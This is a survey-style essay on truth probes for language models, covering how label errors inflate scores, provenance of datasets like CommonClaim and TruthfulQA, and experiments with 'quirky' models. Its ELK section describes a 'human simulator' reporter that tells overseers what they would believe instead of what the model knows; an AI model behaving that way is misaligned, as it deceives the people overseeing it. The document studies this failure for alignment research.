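The first term covers statements that the probe and the label both get right. The second covers those that both get wrong, which count as agreement because there are only two possible answers. With a = 0.95 and e = 0.05, the result is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, so a probe that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5% against the labels.

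Independent errors like these pull every score towards 0.5, but as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, a probe that is right more often will still have a higher expected score. Someone who knows the label error rate e can recover the true accuracy by calculating (score − e)/(1 − 2e), which in this case gives 0.855/0.9 = 0.95.

Shared errors can change the order. Let s be the share of statements that both the probe and the labels get wrong. The agreement is then

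a − e + 2s

Here is what this gives for 1,000 statements with 50 wrong labels.

| Probe | Statements it gets wrong | Of these, how many are mislabelled | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect truth-tracking probe | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Probe with independent mistakes | 50 | 2.5 on average | 90.5% |
| Probe that shares half its mistakes with the labels | 50 | 25 | 95% |
| Labeller-tracking probe | 50 | 50 | 100% |

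The last three probes are equally accurate about the world, but their scores differ by almost ten percentage points. A perfect probe scores 1 − e, so a flawed probe outscores it whenever 2s is greater than 1 − a, which means that more than half of the flawed probe's mistakes are also mistakes in the labels. Scoring the probes on more statements from the same labeller would only make the estimate of this misleading advantage more precise.

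Random errors also do less harm when researchers fit a probe. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, and a share e of each gets the wrong label at random. The two averages that define a mass-mean probe then move towards each other, which on average multiplies θ by 1 − 2e and leaves its direction unchanged. In the earlier example with four cities, the direction turned because the labeller was wrong about the two obscure cities in particular.

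### The human simulator

AI safety researchers were worried about models that copy the labeller before most of the work on truth probes was done. Paul Christiano described the problem in a 2021 blog post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagined training an AI to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about what was going on. The training answers would cover only questions that people can answer reliably.

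Christiano hoped that such an AI would learn to report whatever it had worked out. If it bought a stock because it expected a merger, for example, it would mention the merger when asked. But it might instead learn to predict how a person would answer. The two policies would look alike in training but give different answers to questions that no person could answer unaided.

Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, developed the argument. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. If a thief is going to replace the diamond with a convincing fake, the predicted footage will look normal, but the predictor could hardly have got it right without somehow representing the swap.

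The researchers want to get at this hidden information, so they add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on answers from people who have watched the footage. Two very different reporters might result:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts it into words.
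- The human simulator takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If the labeller judges the footage correctly, both reporters match the label. If the thief has fooled the labeller, the human simulator's "yes" matches the label, and training penalises the direct translator for correctly answering "no". So the human simulator fits the labels at least as well as the direct translator, and better if the labeller makes even one such mistake. Christiano and colleagues remark that simulating the human is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

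A truth probe also reads a model's internal state and learns from labels, so it is a kind of reporter, though a much simpler one. The human simulator corresponds to a labeller-tracking probe. The direct translator roughly corresponds to a truth-tracking probe, except that it gives the predictor's conclusion even when that conclusion is wrong.

### Better-informed labellers

An obvious response is to take the labels from someone who can't be fooled in the same way. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive the observers, and then label what really happened. An operator who has secretly exploited a flaw in the camera's software knows that the footage is fake. Training would penalise a reporter that simulated the observers, because it would get this case wrong.

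But a reporter could still score well by reasoning as a very thorough person would. If people can think of a hundred flaws in the software, the reporter could check for all of them and match the operator's labels without using anything that only the predictor has computed. It would then miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

Scoring truth probes against experts' answers instead of the public's doesn't separate truth from the labeller's opinion, because a probe that tracks the experts' opinions would still pass.

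*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to go beyond any actual evaluator. It trains a model with evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each one is, and then asks it to behave as if its evaluator were ideal. The hope is that the model can learn how answers change as oversight improves and continue the pattern. Evaluators with different weaknesses give more information than a single evaluator, but a mistake they all make would look like part of the pattern.

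### Labelling only easy cases

One could ask the existing labellers only about cases they are sure to get right, instead of finding better labellers. Christiano's blog post took this approach, and Marks and Tegmark's choice of simple, uncontroversial statements has much the same effect.

Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, a labelling error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be tolerable. The dataset with 30 wrong labels in 1,000 has an error rate 300 times as high as 1 in 10,000. The comparison is somewhat too strict for truth probes, because the argument concerns a reporter flexible enough to copy every mistake. A probe can't predict random mistakes on new statements, but it could predict mistakes that follow from an opinion if the model represents that opinion.

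Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing errors in the labels. They would penalise an answer only if a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative, and would train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. They would also relabel or discard the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. The discussion of another post, *a problem and three ideas*, similarly argues that people should compare two answers only when the choice is a "slam dunk", because wherever the labels are wrong, predicting the labeller scores better than reporting the truth.

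Even if every labelling error were removed, a reporter of the truth and a reporter of the labeller's opinion would both fit the labels perfectly, and other influences on training would decide between them. For truth probes, keeping only cases that nobody could get wrong makes it even harder to tell which of the two a probe has found, because truth and opinion agree in all of those cases.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this point formally. In one of its examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same reports, which don't measure sunshine. They can reward correct answers about the wind, but they can't directly check an answer about whether the sun was shining. An AI that says what the developers would conclude from the reports may do as well in training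 as one that gives its own best estimate.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. Such a strategy could still often work. The theorem is about training an AI rather than fitting a probe, but a researcher who chooses a probe only by how well it matches the labels relies on the same kind of evidence.

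Some experimental evidence suggests that correct labels do not determine what a probe tracks. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu checked each answer against an answer key, and in a separate step the model judged whether its own answer was correct. The key and the model's judgement usually agree, but one model calculated that 14 × 14 is 197 and was 86% confident that this was right.

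Lu computed a mass-mean direction from correct and incorrect answers on one of two subjects, without using the models' judgements. He then tested it on the other subject, using only answers where the answer key and the model's judgement conflicted. In all eight comparisons (four models, with each subject used once for fitting), the direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers the model rejected.

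These conflicts came from a selected set of questions, on which the models gave both right and wrong answers and judged them confidently, so the result doesn't measure how often probes go wrong in ordinary use. A probe that follows the model's judgement may even be more useful to someone looking for the model's beliefs. But correct labels in the data used to fit such a probe aren't enough to show that it tracks truth.

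### Simplicity

If the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well, simplicity might still determine which one training produces. Christiano reports that many of the optimistic machine learning researchers he had talked to expected sufficiently capable models to generalise towards honesty. A natural argument for this is that honest reporting is the simpler rule. The direct translator only has to look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator needs a model of how a person thinks. Training that penalises complexity should then favour the translator.

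Christiano and colleagues reply that the comparison depends on the predictor. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. If the predictor stores positions as coordinates, translating them into those terms is easy. But if it represents the world as an enormous number of atoms, or in terms that people have no words for, translation could become arbitrarily complicated. The human simulator would stay about the same size, because people would be no more complicated.

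They find it more promising to penalise computing time. The direct translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to reason from the footage again. They can't rule out that a well-chosen dataset would make this advantage decisive. Such a dataset would need problems that take the simulator a lot of computing time but that the translator can still answer, and they don't know whether one exists.

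In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited other people to try. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. Several people suggested using pairs of futures with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, so one could reward reporters whose answers vary. But a reporter can also vary its answers at random, by picking any story that fits the footage. Even the prizewinning proposals faced counterexamples, although these needed more pessimistic assumptions.

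Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible counterexample, because they want a method that would work for AI systems far more capable than people. They do not claim that training usually produces human simulators. A method that fails their test might still work well on today's language models.

The simplicity argument also applies differently to a truth probe. A linear probe is far too simple to simulate a person, so it has to find a property that the model has already computed. This would prevent the probe from tracking the labeller's opinion only if the model did not represent people's opinions, and a model trained to predict human text probably does, because representing them improves its predictions. For example, representing what a Victorian physician would think about bad air helps a model continue his letter. Christiano similarly argues that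 AI systems whose task already requires predicting people can reuse that machinery to answer questions as a person would.

A linear probe could find the truth or the labeller's opinion equally easily, if the model represents both. Many later texts contradict Victorian physicians, which makes it useful for a model to represent their opinion separately from its other information about disease. The training text contains far fewer corrections of what educated people believe today, so a model may gain little from representing that opinion and the truth separately, and could have a single direction for both.

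## Who decided the labels in published truth datasets

How well a test can separate truth from a group's opinion depends on who supplied its labels. Much of the work on truth probes reuses a few datasets. Marks and Tegmark built three of them, on the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons between numbers. They adapted three others: Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies; CounterFact, which Kevin Meng and colleagues made for research on editing facts in language models; and CommonClaim, a set of machine-written sentences that paid contractors labeled true, false or neither. TruthfulQA, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, contains questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made three newer datasets, on cities, medicines and words.

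| Dataset | Who or what decided | Question behind the label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (Marks and Tegmark) | GeoNames, a geographical database | Which country is this city in? | Filters for size, shared names and recognised countries |
| Spanish translations | A word list and one Spanish speaker | What does this word mean in English? | The same speaker deleted ambiguous words |
| Number comparisons | Arithmetic | Is x larger than y? | None needed |
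| Azaria and Mitchell's statements | Tables of facts; ChatGPT for general science | Is this fact about a company, animal or element right? | Two people reviewed the science statements |
| CounterFact | Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit | Which name completes this fact? | Wikidata's own editing |
| TruthfulQA | Lin, Hilton and Evans | Is this answer literally true? | A supporting source for each question |
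| CommonClaim | Two contractors per statement | Would a typical adult find this accurate? | An entry test, and a comparison of the two labels |
| Cities (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | GeoNames | Which countries have a city of this name? | Filter for size |
| Medical Indications | DrugBank, a drug database, and two programs that read it | Which diseases is this drug indicated for? | Both programs had to recognise the disease |
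| Word Definitions | WordsAPI, an online dictionary | Is this word a synonym or a type of that one? | Filters on the dictionary's entries |

### Labels taken from reference works

Marks and Tegmark built their city statements from GeoNames, using cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and leaving out city-states and cities that share a name. Each of the 748 cities appears in two statements, once with its listed country and once with a country drawn at random. They gave countries with more cities a higher chance of being drawn, so that statements ending in "China" would not be true more often than others.

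One example is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", which is labeled "true". Most governments would agree, but Russia, which annexed Crimea in 2014, would not, and a dataset built from a Russian atlas would have the opposite label. So even a collection that its makers chose for being uncontroversial contains a contested item. I wouldn't call the label a mistake, since it is based on whose territory the city legally is rather than who governs it. But somebody had to pick one of those criteria, and here the choice of database determined which one was used.

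An error about one city in 748 hardly changes a probe's accuracy, but it can spread to other datasets. Marks and Tegmark made more datasets by adding "not" to the city statements or joining two of them with "and" or "or", and they calculated the new labels from the old ones. If a city statement's label were wrong, the labels of its negation and of some compound statements would be wrong too.

The "false" labels are usually less reliable than the "true" ones. People looked up the true statements, but made the false ones by swapping in another name and assuming the result was wrong. CounterFact labels "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish" as true, and Marks and Tegmark paired each such sentence with a false version that the dataset suggests. Swapping names is safe for capitals, because a country rarely has two, but riskier for languages. Rudbeck, a seventeenth-century scholar, also wrote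 in Latin, so replacing "Swedish" with "Latin" would produce a true sentence labelled "false".

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad face the same difficulty with cities. When cities in several countries share a name, they count each pairing of city and country as true, but only for cities of at least 30,000 people. Random pairing could therefore have produced a sentence placing Paris in the United States, which they would have labelled false because Paris, Texas, is below that cutoff.

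For their medical dataset, they took the "indication" text for each drug in DrugBank, kept the first sentence, and ran two programs on it that pick out disease names. They listed a disease for the drug only if both programs recognised it. For lepirudin, which prevents blood clots, only one program marked "coronary syndromes" as a disease, so they left that term out. To make a false statement, they paired the drug with a random disease that shared no words with the drug's list.

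Requiring both programs to agree makes the true statements more reliable but the false ones less reliable. If one program misses a disease, or only a later sentence mentions it, the disease is absent from the list, and the random draw may then select it as a "wrong" disease. The extraction also drops the words around the disease, so it can't distinguish "approved for" from "under investigation for". One published example of a true statement is "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors." PR-104 is an experimental drug that reached cancer trials but has not been approved, so the label is probably wrong.

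Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also wanted statements that a model could not have learned anything about, which they label "neither". They had a program invent names by recombining letter sequences from real ones, and discarded any that they found in a database or that closely matched a Google result. This left 219 of 500 invented cities. They therefore label "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as neither true nor false. The philosopher Bertrand Russell would have called it false, because there is no such city, while P. F. Strawson would have agreed with the dataset. Either rule is defensible, but the dataset counts a probe's answer of "false" as an error. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that probes fitted to human labels may capture "our labeling choices" rather than what the model represents.

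### Statements that a community makes true

For some of these datasets, a better reference work would not help separate truth from opinion. "Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay" is true if English speakers use the two words for the same thing. English speakers as a whole can't be wrong about what their words mean, at least for ordinary words like these, although a lexicographer can be wrong about how people use them.

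Marks and Tegmark built their dataset of Spanish translations from a list of common words, giving half of them a random wrong translation. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted every word with several possible translations, leaving 354 statements. The dataset probably has almost no errors, but it can't show whether a probe tracks what "silla" means or what Spanish speakers take it to mean, because these are the same thing.

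Whether a drug is "indicated for" a disease depends on what medical authorities have decided, and a drug can be indicated for a disease and turn out not to work. A probe could therefore match every label in Medical Indications by tracking those authorities' decisions, without being wrong about any of the statements. Distinguishing a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks medical opinion would require statements about whether the drugs work.

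Number comparisons require the least human judgment to label. Marks and Tegmark used the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. They chose the range partly to make the plots easier to read, but whether sixty-four is larger than eighty-two doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

TruthfulQA comes closest to setting truth against popular belief, since popular belief is often wrong about its questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the questions and the true and false reference answers, citing a source such as a Wikipedia page for each question. A probe that matches these answers isn't simply tracking popular misconceptions, but it could still be tracking what well-read people who check Wikipedia believe. Marks and Tegmark avoided such material, which they call "intentionally misleading".

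### CommonClaim

The labels in CommonClaim record opinions by design. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, were looking for prompts that make a version of GPT-3 produce falsehoods. They needed a classifier that could recognise obvious falsehoods, and they wanted to train it on the model's own sentences. They prompted the model with openings such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:", filtered out the sentences that looked least like factual claims, and kept 20,000 statements.

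English-speaking adults hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, labelled the statements. Their instructions define "reasonably true" as something a typical adult would find accurate, and "reasonably false" as something a typical adult would find inaccurate, misleading, untruthful or "BS". "Neither" covers opinions, vague statements and facts that few people know. The contractors did not have to find out whether a statement was true. The instructions told them to use their best judgment, and suggested that a claim that "sounds simply absurd" probably is.

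To get the job, contractors had to answer six test questions correctly by the researchers' own notion of common knowledge. One was "Social media is harmful to society", and the correct answer was "neither", so anyone who thought the statement was obviously true would have failed. A test like this removes careless workers, but it also selects people who share the researchers' notion of common knowledge, which raises agreement whether or not it raises accuracy.

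Two contractors labelled each statement. They chose the same label for 60.5% of the statements and contradicted each other on 11.7%. On the other 27.7%, only one of them chose "neither". Casper and colleagues count a statement as "neither" if both contractors chose that label or if they contradicted each other, which covered 18% of the statements. Subtracting the contradictions leaves about 6% on which both chose "neither", so both chose "true" or both chose "false" on about 54%.

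| The two contractors' labels | Share of statements | Combined label |
|---|---|---|
| Both "true" or both "false" | about 54% | the label they share |
| Both "neither" | about 6% | neither |
| One "neither", the other "true" or "false" | 27.7% | the other's label |
| One "true", the other "false" | 11.7% | neither |

Casper and colleagues write that "common knowledge-true" differs from true, and give examples. "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" has the label "true" because it is a common misconception, though the humps actually contain fat. The statement that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived has the label "neither" because they judged that too few people know it. They also acknowledge cultural bias, since what a typical adult knows depends on where they live. Some labels also depend on the date. "Barack Obama is the current President of the United States"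 has the label "false", which would have been wrong before January 2017.

Marks and Tegmark then turned part of CommonClaim into a test set with only two labels, TRUE and FALSE. They kept the statements that both contractors had labelled true or both had labelled false, and removed enough of the true ones to balance the two groups. This left 4,450 statements, or 22% of the original dataset.

Marks and Tegmark quote the statement "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is labelled true. A botanist would agree, but a cook might not, and the US Supreme Court ruled in an 1893 tariff case that tomatoes were vegetables. Another statement they quote is that Argentina has the second-highest human development index in Latin America after Chile, a ranking that can change from one year to the next. They warn that the statements can be ambiguous or have an unclear truth value. They use the set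 only as a harder test for probes trained on other data, so their main results do not depend on it.

Keeping only the statements on which both contractors agreed removes those that one contractor mislabeled by mistake, but it doesn't remove widespread misconceptions, because two people are likely to agree on them. If both contractors marked the camel sentence as true, it passed the filter, and a probe that correctly classified it as false would be scored as wrong. The instructions for this dataset asked for the consensus of typical adults, as the contractors imagined them, whereas with most truth datasets one has to argue that the labels might reflect a consensus.

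Others have continued to use the set as a test of truth. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes it among its factual datasets and mentions that it contains "annotation noise". That term fairly describes a contractor clicking the wrong button, but it is a poor description of the camel sentence, since more contractors would probably give the same label.

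### Labels that language models write or check

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the contractors with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), asking it whether each of the 20,000 sentences was commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither. It chose the same label as the contractors for 54% of them, not much better than the roughly 39% expected if it had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Of the statements the contractors had labelled false, ChatGPT labelled about a quarter false and about half "neither".

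Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. The contractors judged whether a typical adult would find a statement accurate, whereas ChatGPT judged whether it was commonly *known* to be true. Many people believe that camels store water in their humps, but nobody can know it, because it is false. A model that took ChatGPT's question literally should therefore disagree with the contractors about every popular misconception.

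Casper and colleagues compared the labels in use by training one group of classifiers on each set and searching for prompts that led GPT-3 to produce text the classifiers called false. With the human labels, the search found prompts about American politics, which produced text on topics that often attract misinformation. With ChatGPT's labels, the classifiers called 76% of the resulting text false, but it was mostly abuse or strings of computer code. The researchers concluded that human labels were essential. Their finding was about a model from 2023, and today's models would surely make far fewer factual mistakes.

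Whether labeling statements with a model removes human judgment depends on what the model consults, even as models improve. If it looks up a city or runs a calculation, the label is as good as the source or the program, just as it would be for a person. If it answers from memory, the label reflects what people wrote in its training text and how people or other models rated its answers in further training. The label then still contains human judgment, along with any misconceptions that the model under study shares, but that judgment is harder to trace. Researchers can ask a contractor why she chose a label, or look up who edited a Wikidata entry. They can also ask a model for its reason, but the reason it gives may not be what led to the label.

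Models also affect the labels less directly, by writing the statements. ChatGPT wrote Azaria and Mitchell's general science statements, and two people then reviewed them. The reviewers could remove a statement they knew was wrong, but an error ChatGPT had picked up from popular science writing might look right to them. GPT-3 wrote every sentence in CommonClaim, and asking a model for a "counterintuitive fact" is a good way to get plausible falsehoods. This increases the share of statements on which a typical adult's impression is unreliable, though it doesn't make any label wrong.

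### Auditing an answer key

Labels can also be wrong even when the answer key is correct. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to quiz questions were right. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 training questions, too many to mark by hand. A program marked each answer correct if its text was similar enough to a reference answer.

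Sometimes a model didn't answer but asked for clarification, for example about which of several people with the same name the question meant. The program marked this as incorrect, although asking a question is not a factual error. Bhandari and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, go through all the answers and count such cases. These are the rates for the three models they studied, on three collections of questions:

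| Model | TriviaQA (test questions) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.3% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.0% | 6.1% | 21.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 1.3% | 5.8% | 15.6% |

PopQA asks about obscure people and things, often with ambiguous names, which probably explains its high rates. With the same questions and answer key, 4% of labels were bad for one model and 22% for another. A benchmark's reported error rate therefore may not apply to a probe study that uses the benchmark, because the rate also depends on the matching rule and on how the studied model tends to respond.

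These percentages are shares of all answers, but the affected answers are all labelled "incorrect", so the share of "incorrect" answers that contain no factual error must be higher. The researchers suggest this may be one reason their probes, trained on TriviaQA, did less well on PopQA.

A language model is well suited to auditing for this fault because recognising a request for clarification takes hardly any knowledge of the world, so a misconception that Claude shares with the other models is unlikely to affect the count. The audit would not catch a reference answer that is wrong or out of date, or a correct answer in wording that the program failed to match. To find those, somebody has to look up the facts again, preferably in a different source.

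### What agreement between labellers can reveal

When nobody can look up the facts again, researchers usually report how often their labellers agree. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to see what such a figure measures. They treat a label as a measurement of a true value, and divide the error into three parts:

error = β + ρ + σ

In the full model, β, ρ and σ add up to a score that determines the probability of a correct label. β covers whatever makes a statement hard for everybody, such as ambiguity. ρ is a lasting difference between one annotator and others, and σ is the effect of the occasion. The paper illustrates ρ with an annotator without medical training, who might twice reject the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures. To illustrate σ, it describes an annotator who might correctly accept that Venus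 is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, and then reject the same claim on a second occasion because of tiredness.

Asking the same person again helps against σ, and asking more people helps against ρ. Neither helps much against β, because every annotator faces the same statement. The camel sentence is an example of β because it misleads most people in the same direction, even though it isn't ambiguous.

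Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. The same annotators reviewed the labels two months later. When the researchers counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for the others. When they instead counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it, almost all of the structured variation was between annotators rather than between sentence pairs. They conclude that much of the disagreement arose because annotators read the sentences differently, each with some consistency. Part of CommonClaim's 27.7% may be of this kind, since sensible people can differ about how obscure a fact must be before it stops being common knowledge.

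In the first of these analyses, Chew and colleagues measured errors as departures from the annotators' consensus, because they had no independent record of the right answers. This matters for truth labels because if all four annotators made the same mistake, the analysis would have counted no errors. The framework allows for shared error, but data from annotators alone can't show how large it is.

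A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two people label statements as true or false, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree on 80% of the statements, then p is about 0.89, which seems to imply that each labeller is about 89% accurate. (This assumes they are right more often than wrong, because the equation has a second solution, 0.11.) Both would be wrong on only 1.3% of the statements.

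Without independence, the conclusion disappears. On the 20% of statements where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so two equally accurate people each make mistakes on 10% of all statements. To this one has to add the share s on which both are wrong. Each person's accuracy is therefore

90% − s

and the agreement rate says nothing about s.

| Statements both get wrong (s) | Accuracy of each labeller | Errors among the statements they agree on |
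|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1.3% (independent mistakes) | 89% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 37.5% |

In all four rows, the two people agree on 80% of the statements. The last column shows the result of keeping only those statements, as Marks and Tegmark did with CommonClaim. This filter removes the mistakes that only one person made but keeps those that both made. If people make mistakes independently, few of the remaining labels are wrong. If they share misconceptions, the remaining errors are the ones that favour a probe that tracks their opinion.

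The CommonClaim contractors are close to this example, agreeing on about 82% of the statements that both labelled true or false. If they made mistakes independently, each was about 90% accurate at judging what a typical adult would find accurate, which is different from judging what is true.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses logic alone to work out what agreement and disagreement between experts imply, without assuming independence. If two experts give different answers to a question that has one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on every question, they could both be entirely right, entirely wrong, or anything in between.

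He counts the possible results that fit the observed answers. Suppose someone labels ten statements, four of them true and six false. Anywhere from zero to four of the "true" labels may be right, which gives five possibilities, and the six "false" labels give seven. There are 5 × 7 = 35 combinations, ranging from no correct labels to ten. A second labeller rules out some combinations for the pair, but only where the two disagree. If they agree on 80% of the statements, for instance, they can't both be more than 90% accurate. Logic provides only that upper limit, which is the first row of the table.

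Corrada-Emmanuel's own example is MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people and language models judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Human experts agreed on about 80% of these comparisons, but it isn't clear that every comparison has a correct verdict. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that his method can't settle whether a correct answer key exists. It can show that no key would make all the graders as accurate as somebody requires.

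He proposes that anyone who builds an answer key from disagreeing experts should report the highest accuracy that all the experts could have, given their disagreements. This would be an easy improvement for truth datasets, since it turns "the annotators agreed 80% of the time" into "at least one annotator was wrong on at least 10% of the statements". It would also make clear that the figure only limits how good the labels could be, and that estimating how good they are requires some idea of s.

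## Experiments that set truth apart from someone's opinion

If two sources share a mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Some researchers therefore use known statements on which two sources of answers conflict, and check which source a probe follows. When one source is right and the other is wrong, this seems to test truth against opinion directly, though what it can show depends on who decided which source was right.

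### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose answers depend on a name in the prompt. They fine-tuned (trained further) eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, making 96 models in all. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice, and to follow a rule that produces fairly plausible mistakes when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts only the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he rejects 12 + 15 = 27 and accepts 12 + 15 = 37.

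They then fitted linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, as they were for allies in Jayabahu's game. A probe fitted on these prompts might find either one, but the two differ on Bob's prompts.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly kept following the correct answer when the model was giving Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measure this as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

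(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Every AUC here measures agreement with the correct answers. The floor is the AUC of a probe that learns Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe that learns the correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best method used logistic regression on pairs of activations, one with each possible answer added to the question, and recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

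The results of the harder test varied between datasets, and so did the source of the correct answers.

| Question | What fixed the correct answer | Bob's rule | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | Arithmetic | Accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one | 81% |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | A table of world cities | Accept cities east of Greenwich | 92% |
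| Is this product review positive? | The reviewer's star rating | Look for words on a list of 2,000 positive ones | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Crowd workers | Look for negations such as "not" | 86% |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Crowd workers | Accept any answer that appears in the accompanying passage | 40% |

The choice of layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the kind of prompt the probes were fitted to. This rule can be used without knowing where the model's output is wrong.

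The researchers also ran the test in reverse, fitting probes to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts and testing them on Alice's prompts. These probes also tended not to follow the model's output. Only two answers are possible where Alice and Bob disagree, so a probe that didn't give Alice's answer must have given Bob's. The models had apparently computed both sets of answers whichever name appeared, and the labels determined which set the probe found. A probe can therefore recover the right answer from a model that outputs a wrong one, but it does so because someone fitted it to right answers.

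Alice is a labeller too. The models learned her answers from an answer key, so if crowd workers had got a science question wrong, the models would have learned the mistake as Alice's answer, and the scoring would have counted it as correct. This hardly matters for sums, but it could for the science questions. Mallen and colleagues say they avoided subjects in which human experts struggle because they would have had no ground truth to measure progress against.

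For several datasets, the prompt asks what a character thinks, such as "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" Under Bob's rule, the correct answer is "yes" because Sydney is east of Greenwich, so the model isn't being untruthful when it gives that answer. These datasets still show that a probe can distinguish a fact from what a named character thinks about it.

The experiment can't distinguish the truth from what a typical well-informed writer would say, because Alice's answers match both. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no robust philosophical definition of truth. One of the properties they use instead is that truth correlates with human judgment where people are confident. Before the experiments, they also considered whether a model might keep one central representation in every context and adjust its output to suit the character. They describe this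 representation as "the representation of truth, or some typical persona(s)".

### Beliefs that people no longer hold

Beliefs from earlier centuries are a more natural contrast with truth than Bob's opinions about hemispheres, which nobody really holds. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested probes on these older beliefs. They chose ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they had 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the character would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They also had 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which the character would have rejected.

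They built their probe from 800 true and 800 false statements in Marks and Tegmark's datasets. Truths that the characters would have accepted had an average score of 0.41, while era-believed statements averaged −1.10 and era-false ones −0.97. The probe therefore scored both kinds of falsehood as false, whatever people once thought of them. If it had tracked Victorian opinion, Darwin's era-believed statements would have scored about the same as truths he accepted.

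The model also seems to represent past opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a second probe to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (1 would mean the same direction). Some of this accuracy may come from subject matter, because the era-believed statements include many superseded theories and the era-false ones include invented historical events. But the result fits the idea that representing an outdated opinion separately helps a model when later texts contradict that opinion.

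Sturgeon and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They put Llama 3.3 70B into character in several ways. In each case, the probe's scores for era-believed statements rose relative to its scores for era-false statements. The relative rise was 0.86 with a prompt describing the character, 0.46 with 32 biographical questions and answers, and 0.93 after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. All three differences were positive for each of the 15 characters.

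These shifts were too small to make the falsehoods look true. On a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1, fine-tuning moved the false statements people believed in that era up by only 0.05. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned model kept asserting the claim only 14% of the time.

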